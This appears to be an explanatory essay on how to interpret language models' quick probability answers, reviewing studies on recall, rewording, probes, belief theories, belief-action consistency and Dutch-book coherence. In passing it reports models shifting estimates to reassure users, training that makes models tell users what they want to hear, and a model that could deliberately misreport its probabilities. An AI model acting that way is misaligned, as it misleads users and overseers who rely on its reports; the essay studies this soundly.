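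### When the prompt contains the data

Recall is much less of a problem if the tester invents the data and puts it in the prompt. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave six models the results of draws from made-up distributions. One prompt describes 60 draws, each with three properties: X is A or B, Y is C or D, and Z is E, F or G. The prompt then lists how often each of the twelve combinations came up, such as ten times for A, D and E together.

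The models had to find the most common outcome, estimate probabilities or produce new draws. Some questions were about all the outcomes and others were conditional. To find the chance of F given A, for example, a model has to find the 30 draws with A, count the 9 that also have F, and divide 9 by 30 to get 30%. The table shows how much of the probability the models put in the wrong place when there were 54 possible combinations.

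| Model | All outcomes | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.01% | 1.6% |

Estimating the probability of each outcome only requires dividing its listed count by the total, and every model did that well. Errors appeared when a model had to select and add counts before dividing. One of the models was built to reason, so not all the scores are for immediate answers.

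In the example prompt, 15 of the 30 draws with A also have E, so the chance of E given A is exactly 50%. A model that ignored the data and defaulted to 50% would also be correct, so this question can't show whether a model used the data.

Pournemat and colleagues also replaced the counts with the raw list of draws. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini had been almost perfect at finding the most common outcome from the counts, but with the raw list their accuracy fell steadily as the number of possible outcomes grew. When GPT-4.1 mini could run code to count the draws, its accuracy almost fully recovered. The models could compare counts but had trouble counting. Supplying a missing step and checking whether the answer improves is a good way to find where a model fails.

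### Rewording, repeating and adding tokens

Wording can affect results even when the problem is purely numerical. Pournemat and colleagues kept the numbers the same but renamed the outcomes after things such as fruits, car brands and American states. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy hardly changed, but Qwen2.5-7B's dropped sharply for some kinds of name. Even swapping which name went with which count changed the results, so the researchers used ten arrangements of the counts for each task and ran ten prompts on each.

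This resembles the drop Avena and colleagues found when they retold familiar probability puzzles as new stories. A drop after rewording suggests recall only if the new version is equally hard and clear. If performance also drops for a problem the tester has just invented, as it did with Qwen2.5-7B, the cause can't be a memorised answer to that problem.

Rewording also adds random variation, which can make a coherent model look incoherent. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and measured the gap between the direct answer and the combined parts each time. If the gap is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, it is mostly noise. If it stays on one side of zero, the model's judgments really do conflict. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted that:

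(lasting gap)² = average of (mean gap)² − σ²/3,

where σ is the typical variation between wordings.

Before the correction, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, equivalent to about 6.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Afterward, GLM's lasting gap was under 3 points and could easily have been zero, while Gemini's was about 7. Averaging repeated answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but not Gemini's.

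Asking a model the same question repeatedly, at a temperature above zero, can distinguish routes that produce similar average answers. Suppose one model answers 0.168 in 70% of runs and 0.5 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.27. A second model uses five imagined rolls and pulls a correct estimate towards 0.5, which gives an average of 0.263. Their individual answers differ because the first model switches between two numbers, while the second model's answers vary around its average.

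A narrow spread doesn't prove recall, because a rough estimate can also come out as 15% every time. Models produce certain round numbers more often than others, and chat training makes their outputs less varied. Each repeat must also be a separate request, because Pournemat and colleagues found that draws produced in one reply were not independent. The draws from the two strongest models matched the target distribution better than truly random draws would have, presumably because the earlier draws were part of each model's input. When GPT-4.1 mini produced one draw per request, it strongly favoured the common outcomes and rarely gave the rare ones.

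The order of the options also needs checking. When Joy listed the same options in a different order, Laya's top choice changed in 62–77% of comparisons and Jev's in 6–20%. Repeating an identical request changed Jev's top choice in only 1 of 180 comparisons, so most of its variation came from the order.

A tester with a limited number of requests has to choose between asking more questions and repeating each one more often. For yes-or-no questions, Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, recommends using roughly as many questions as repeats per question. With 400 requests, a tester would ask about 20 questions 20 times each.

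Adding filler tokens before the answer is the least useful test for telling the routes apart. If filler makes an estimate more accurate, the model probably needed extra computation, which is evidence against recall of a single stored fact. But filler also helped models chain several recalled facts together, and it made Gemini 3 Pro worse at arithmetic, so neither a gain nor a drop in accuracy points clearly to one route.

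### Looking inside the network

With open models, researchers can also examine the network's internal activity while it answers. To use a probe on the die question, they would ask the model about dice of many sizes, record the activity, and fit a simple formula that predicts a quantity such as ln n from it. If the formula also works for new sizes, the activity contains information about ln n.

That would not show that the network used ln n to answer. A network that represents a number's size for any purpose probably contains enough information to recover the number's logarithm. A probe also can't distinguish a model that uses the formula from one that has stored a table of prime counts. For dice with 100, 300, 1000, 3000 and 10,000 sides, the correlation between 1/ln n and the true share of primes is above 0.99, so a probe that finds one will almost certainly find the other.

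A network can also contain the right numbers and still give a wrong answer. In the incorrect sums that Brauer and colleagues examined, the network usually contained both of the numbers to be added.

An intervention is a stronger test because it changes the internal quantity without changing the prompt. Suppose the prompt still describes a 1024-sided die, but the tester edits the activity so that the probe reads 5.70, the logarithm of 300, instead of 6.93. A network that computes 1/ln n from this quantity should now answer 0.175 instead of 0.144, while one that looks up a stored share should still answer 0.168. It is important to predict the exact new answer, because almost any large edit will change the answer in some way.

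Juan and colleagues intervened in this way when they inserted part of the pattern for 57 into a run that was about to write 52. The second digit usually changed to match. This is good evidence, which a probe alone could not have provided, that the pattern helps determine the answer.

Interventions can mislead too. An edit made in the last few layers may simply raise the probability of the token "0.175" without showing how the network normally reaches its answer. The tester should edit earlier layers and compare the result with an equally large edit in a random direction. Copying all the activity from a prompt about a 300-sided die would also prove little, since it is much like changing the number in the prompt. If an edit doesn't change the answer, the network may have a second copy of the quantity or another way to get the result, like the overlapping arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues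 found.

For GPT-4o, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect, the best available evidence would be its immediate answers for dice of many different sizes.

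## What a quick number shows about a model's beliefs

Even if further tests confirmed that GPT-4o used the prime number theorem to reach 0.144, it would be unclear whether GPT-4o believes that the die has a 14.4% chance of landing on a prime. That depends on what a belief is, and people who study language models disagree about it.

### Three views of belief

Smolin and Wilder take their interpretationist definition of belief from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Under this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

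GPT-4o would then believe the probability was 14.4% if that figure also predicted its bets, advice and answers to related questions. It wouldn't matter how the model reached the number, so a recalled 16.8% could be a belief in the same way. A default 50% could be one too if the model acted as though half of all rolls were prime. In practice, a default is likely to predict the model's behavior badly, because no rational player could give a 50% chance to rolling a prime from each quarter of the die.

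Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the network instead, because they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable ones. An experimenter can pay people to report their beliefs honestly. Suppose someone announces a probability x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A person who thinks the chance of a prime is 16.8% can expect an average of 86 cents from announcing 16.8%, but only 75 cents from announcing 50%. A model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether money would motivate it if it could.

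They propose four standards for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, meaning it roughly obeys logic and probability and doesn't change when someone rephrases a claim. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works across different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Finally, the network should use it to produce its output.

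High accuracy doesn't show that a probe reads a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that other researchers had built for this purpose, which had scored over 80% on a set of common facts without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had picked up something other than truth that matched it in the original sentences.

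These standards apply to internal states, so a reply of "0.168" alone can't show whether a model meets them. A recalled count would be a poor candidate for a belief if the model could use it only when the question contained the word "prime". An approximation would be a better candidate if the same internal estimate also guided the model's bets and its answers about other ranges. A 50-50 default is harder to judge. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing models on claims nobody could know, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. For such claims, 50% is a sensible degree of belief, but for the die it means the model has failed to use what it knows about primes.

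A third view is that a stated number is only text, not the model's opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. On this view, a recalled 16.8% reflects the training text, an approximated 14.4% reflects the network's arithmetic, and a reply of 50% may just repeat what people write when they don't know.

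Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A network trained to predict text might likewise track the truth because that improves its predictions. This shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have none.

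### Do a model's choices contain more than its number?

If a stated probability is only text, it may be unrelated to what the model does in another conversation. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests for a connection in four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it read the same description of the patient and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Each task had 200 patients, and the models judged each patient five times.

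One test checks whether the model's choice contains information about the patient that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and 30 of them have it, so the number is perfectly calibrated. Asked for diagnoses in separate conversations, the model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of the 100. If 24 of those 40 have it but only 6 of the other 60 do, the model could tell many of the sick patients from the healthy ones, even though it gave them all the same probability. A near-rational agent that really believed every patient had a 30% chance couldn't have done that.

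The other test checks whether, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards choices that make more sense if the patient is ill. Neither test assumes that the model has a particular goal or always makes the best choice, so cautious and bold models can both pass.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choices contained information that the stated probabilities did not. To measure how much, the researchers trained a program to predict each patient's true condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the choice together. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the program's error, and on how many tasks the choices moved strictly with the stated probability.

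| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% interval | Tasks with strict movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |

The extra information was often too small to be very useful. Adding the choice clearly improved the predictions in only 8 of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. In six of the seven combinations without strict movement, the choices were still consistent with a weaker rule that lets them stay the same as the number rises but not move the wrong way. The exception was Llama on fever.

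The prompt asked for the chances of "No" and "Yes" and allowed no other text. Llama 4 Scout doesn't reason before it replies, so it answered immediately, and GPT-5 at minimal reasoning may have answered almost immediately. The other two set-ups reasoned first. GPT-5's results were very similar at minimal and high reasoning, so reasoning did not clearly bring its numbers and choices closer together. The prompt's format example showed "0.50" for both labels, which may have pulled some answers towards 50%.

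A model could fail the first test even if it had a stable belief. When a model gave a probability for the same patient several times, its answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If those answers were noisy reports of one belief, a choice based on that belief would add information beyond any single report. Poor calibration is a less likely explanation, because the choices still added information after the researchers adjusted the probabilities to match how often patients had each condition.

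The test would help detect a default. If a model gives 50% for every patient but diagnoses them well, it is clearly not acting on that number. But if it gives 50% and always declines to decide, it passes, because its choices contain no information. Passing both tests shows only that a model has behaved like some near-rational agent who holds the stated probabilities. As the paper acknowledges, a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

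### One hidden variable behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat a model's belief as a hidden variable and each answer as a noisy report of it. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result.

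Each case came with sixteen prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one as a range and one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision, and twelve of these formed matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least 33.3%. The second stated that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third offered a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. Someone who maximises expected value should switch from no to yes at a probability of one third in all three.

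The researchers gave each case one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, and related it to the chance of a "yes" by

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)),

where α and β depend on the prompt and β is positive. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when ln(z / (1 − z)) equals −α/β. A large β means that the model switches sharply at that point, and a small one means that it wavers. If the sixteen answers had nothing in common, no value of z could predict them.

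Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden variable z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden variable did not improve them, so one number per case was enough. For the strongest models, the predictions were also accurate for kinds of decisions and subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

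In the best models, a single stated probability kept over 90% of z's predictive performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number is disconnected text. But Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models hold beliefs.

Weaker models responded differently to equivalent decisions, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on the same odds described as a threshold. This could be a sensible dislike of risk. The strongest models hardly showed the effect. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models also have something like degrees of belief, which push all their answers in the same direction but don't correspond to exact probabilities.

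The prompts for the kidney and Werewolf tasks told the model to give its reasoning before each answer, so none of this tested immediate answers. The sixteen answers may have agreed partly because a strong model reaches the same conclusion each time it reasons through the question. The medical results for Llama 4 Scout are more direct evidence about immediate answers. They are less favorable, but Llama was also the weakest model in that study.

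#### Whose belief is it?

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a model's answer depends on which reasoning it writes. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five pieces of reasoning about a case without giving a number. After each piece, the model gave a probability five times. Across 30 cases in each area, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

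This makes it less clear whether the belief belongs to the model, meaning the trained weights that every conversation shares, or to an instance, meaning those weights together with the text of one conversation. Both seem to matter. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict decisions made after a different piece, but answers given after the same reasoning as the decision generally predicted it better.

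A model that answers immediately writes no reasoning first, so its answer may measure more directly what the weights produce from the question alone. But that answer could be a poor predictor of what the same model will do after reasoning. Someone who wants to know how an AI agent will act should probably ask for the number after the agent has reasoned, in the same conversation.

### When confidence and actions disagree

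Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion than Smolin and Wilder, arguing in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that models' stated confidence doesn't align with their actions. Researchers usually check confidence on fixed sets of questions, but people increasingly use models as agents that take a series of actions. Among other tests, Pal and colleagues checked whether models' bets on events go in the same direction as their stated beliefs.

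*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that Pal and colleagues had no formal account of when beliefs and actions should match. This matters because the right bet depends on the odds. A player who gives an event a 40% chance should bet on it if a win pays twice the stake. But poor odds can't explain every mismatch, and Smolin and Wilder found the same kind of inconsistency in their weaker models. The two papers disagree mainly about what mismatches mean. Smolin and Wilder think a mismatch can be a noisy or badly scaled expression of one underlying belief.

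Confidence can also predict what a model will do without being a good guide to whether it is right. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models without reasoning answered questions, reported their confidence, and then decided whether to give each answer to a user or withhold it. Their confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was correct. An interpretationist could count such a number as evidence of a belief because it predicts an action, but it would do worse on Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy.

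This is compatible with the finding of Wang and colleagues that models kept answering when their stated confidence was too low to justify the risk, although the two seem to conflict. A model might be more likely to stand by the answers it is confident in and still ignore how bad a mistake would be.

Another way to test a belief is to challenge it. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model belief-consistent if, on average, it backs down no more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model can be stubborn or deferential overall and still meet this standard. For the die, a tester could reply "Are you sure? I think it's 30%." A model that recalled the count should back down less often than one that said 50% by default. If both backed down equally often, their stated confidence would be a poor guide to how firmly they held the number.

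### Training a model to act on its own number

Small models often contradict themselves within a single reply. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested six of them, with up to 12 billion parameters, on cases from 20 data sets. In one case, a 27-year-old student has failed every course so far. Offering support that turns out to be unnecessary costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Offering support is the better choice if the chance of dropping out is at least

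100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%.

If a model gives a probability of 40% and still withholds support, its decision contradicts its probability. When the models gave only a probability and a decision, with no reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions were contradictory in this way. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones.

Mentioning costs in the prompt also shifted the models' probabilities by about 16–24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, although costs have no bearing on whether a student will drop out. When the researchers removed one or both costs, which makes the decision impossible to justify, the models rarely noticed. They correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of cases. This is a further reason to doubt that an immediate choice comes from weighing a probability against the payoffs.

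The researchers then fine-tuned each model to agree with its own estimates. They first asked the model for a probability five times without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. For each decision, they trained the model to give that average and the action it implied. They never trained the models on what had happened to the student or on anyone else's probability.

Training reduced both problems in every model. When the models answered immediately, the shift caused by mentioning costs fell to 2–12 points. They made about as few contradictory decisions in subject areas absent from training as in familiar ones. They had more trouble when the prompt described costs in an unfamiliar way. If the training had included no bets or trades, for example, a model might fail to apply the same rule to a bet. For entirely new types of description, 16–43% of decisions still contradicted the stated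 probability.

It is debatable whether this training changes a model's beliefs or only its outputs. It was designed to leave the probabilities alone and change what the model does with them. A model that had answered 50% by default would learn to keep saying 50% and to act on it, which would make it more coherent but no better informed. The models did well in new subject areas, which suggests they learned something general about combining a probability with costs, but they did less well with new descriptions, which suggests they also relied on familiar wording.

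An interpretationist would say that if a model's stated number now predicts its decisions across many situations, the model has become easier to describe as having a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein would want to know whether the number and the decision come from the same internal state, which the experiment didn't examine. The model gave both in one reply, so it could have adjusted one to match the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because its numbers also stayed close to those it had given in separate conversations.

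Training of this kind would make agreement between a model's numbers and its actions weaker evidence about its beliefs. At present, it is informative when a model's choices match the probability it gave in another conversation, because nobody trained the model to make them match. After such training, a match would mainly show that the training worked.

### Probabilities quoted as a model's opinion

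The probability a chatbot gives can depend heavily on how someone asks for it. People still quote these numbers as the model's opinion when they ask how likely it is that researchers will solve AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) or that the chatbot itself is conscious.

In a small informal experiment, GPT-4o estimated the chance that alignment would be solved before 2040. The prompt described the reader as either a researcher or a policy-maker, and half the versions included a request to reassure that reader. The request raised the estimate by nearly 30% for both kinds of reader. Repeating the question in the same conversation lowered the estimate when the prompt included the request and raised it when it didn't.

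The result shows that the number can reflect the purpose of the reply as well as any estimate behind it, so quoting the number alone leaves out that purpose. It doesn't show that GPT-4o has no opinion. A doctor who wants to calm a patient might choose a more reassuring number without changing their own view. The experiment used only eight conversations for each version, and GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, so its answers were not immediate.

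A larger comparison in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* suggests that models differ a lot in this respect. The researchers repeated their medical questions with a warning that each answer would be scored by its squared error. This is the written equivalent of the payments for honesty, though no money changed hands. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated a question without the warning. Llama's changed by about 22 percentage points, compared with 10 for a plain repeat. The researchers requested accuracy rather than reassurance, so the stronger models might still have changed their answers to comfort someone.

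#### Why the usual tests don't reach these questions

The tests that worked on patients need many similar cases. Checking whether choices contain extra information requires knowing which patients were ill. Smolin and Wilder's method can infer z without knowing the outcomes, but they used hundreds of cases in each area to learn how each prompt relates to z. Whether alignment will be solved by 2040 is a single case, and a model whose numbers match its decisions about kidney disease may have no comparable estimate for it.

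Herrmann and Levinstein face the same difficulty when studying a model's internal states. They exclude claims such as "artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence within the next decade" from accuracy tests because nobody knows whether they are true. An observer might get around this by finding an internal signal that tracks truth on settled questions in many subjects and then reading the same signal on disputed ones, which is one reason uniformity across subjects matters.

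On settled questions, other properties match truth, so a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect whether most Westerners believe a claim or whether it is easy to verify online. A true claim about the capital of France is also widely believed and easy to verify, but a true claim about the future of AI may be neither. On questions like that, the probe might detect a common opinion in the training text rather than anything the model has worked out.

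The same ambiguity affects a quick answer about alignment. If a model gives a 30% chance that alignment will be solved by 2040, the figure may be repeated from a survey or a well-known blog post, blended from several such figures, or based on how often predictions about difficult research come true. If it answers 50%, it may have no estimate. With the die, a tester can change the number of sides and predict how the answer would change under each route. If the tester moves the alignment date from 2040 to 2045, the probability shouldn't fall, but no formula gives how much, if at all, it should rise.

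#### Checks that still work

A tester can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent without knowing the outcome. For example, the tester can ask in separate conversations for the chance that alignment is solved by 2035, by 2040 and by 2045, using the same definition of "solved" each time, and check that the answers never decrease. The tester can also ask for the chance that alignment remains unsolved by one of those dates, and check that it adds up to 100% with the chance that alignment is solved by then.

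Suppose a model gives incoherent probabilities for a die roll, such as 17% for a prime and 75% for any other number. Someone could buy two tickets from it at those odds, paying 17 cents for one that pays a dollar if the roll is prime and 75 cents for one that pays a dollar if it isn't. One of the tickets must pay, so the buyer spends 92 cents and gains 8 cents whatever the roll. A set of bets that guarantees such a profit is called a Dutch book.

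*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to forecasts about stocks. The open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions on each of 100 occasions. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the money staked and was at least 1% on 6 occasions. Rounding could explain at most 0.005%, so the forecasts were incoherent, but usually only slightly. Stocks have long price records and standard ways of describing risk, so a model may be less consistent about alignment than about stocks.

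If a model's answers about alignment are coherent, it is more reasonable to treat them as one view. Coherence doesn't make that view well informed, though, because the model could have copied the whole set of forecasts from a single report.

#### Questions about the model itself

A model's probability that a language model is conscious is even harder to check than its probability that alignment will be solved by 2040. People may be able to tell by then, at least roughly, whether alignment has been solved. But no agreed event would settle whether a model is conscious, so that question might never be resolved, and there are no settled cases of conscious language models to check the model's probabilities against.

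Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models can predict if they will succeed at a given task. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this. So a model's numbers about itself can contain some information, although they need correcting. Barkan and colleagues could measure the overconfidence because each task ended in success or failure, but nobody can do the same for a model's estimate of the probability that it is conscious.

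Training also makes a model's stated probability harder to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein note that training on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* raises the possibility that fine-tuning leads a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. This could easily happen with questions about a model's own nature, since its developer may have views on how it should answer them. If a company trained a model to express uncertainty about its consciousness, a reply of 50% or 20% might reflect only that training.

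### From one answer to a pattern of choices

One immediate answer shows that the model produced this number in response to this wording. Sometimes the number also suggests how the model reached it, as 0.144 does for the die. If the correct answer is known, we can see how close the model came. But one answer can't show whether the model would give the same number to a different reader, or act on it.

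Repeated answers in separate conversations give a better idea of what the model typically says than a single answer does. If the number stays close to 30% when the wording, the order of the options and the stated audience all change, the model can fairly be described as tending to say about 30%. If it moves between 15% and 60%, the range is more informative than an average, which would hide how much the answer depends on the way the question is asked. Even a stable number could be a recalled figure or a firmly learned default.

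How often a model gives an answer is not a reliable measure of the probability it assigns to that answer. Foster told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 10%, and the other letter the rest of the time. Without a random-number tool, none of them did so reliably. So if a model answers "yes" in 70 of 100 conversations about whether alignment will be solved, it doesn't necessarily put the chance at 70%. The split may also depend on the options' labels and order, as it did in Foster's experiment.

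A model's choices add the most evidence about its beliefs when they come from separate conversations, cover many cases and can't all be explained by the same habit. Suppose a model's direct estimates of the chance of rolling a prime, for dice of many sizes, matched its choices between bets with equal payouts. An observer could then predict its behaviour from its stated numbers, and an interpretationist would say that it has beliefs about how common primes are. On Herrmann and Levinstein's view, the match would be a good reason to look inside the network for the state responsible.

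An observer could ask a model, in separate conversations, whether a charity should fund research that is useful only if AI alignment is still unsolved in 2040, whether a student should begin a career in the field, and which of two bets on when alignment will be solved looks better. If the model gives a 90% chance of a solution by 2040 but recommends all the long-term projects, its estimate is at least hard to interpret. The advice also depends on costs and values, which the model may weigh in its own way, so a few such answers can cast doubt on the 90% without being enough to produce a better estimate.
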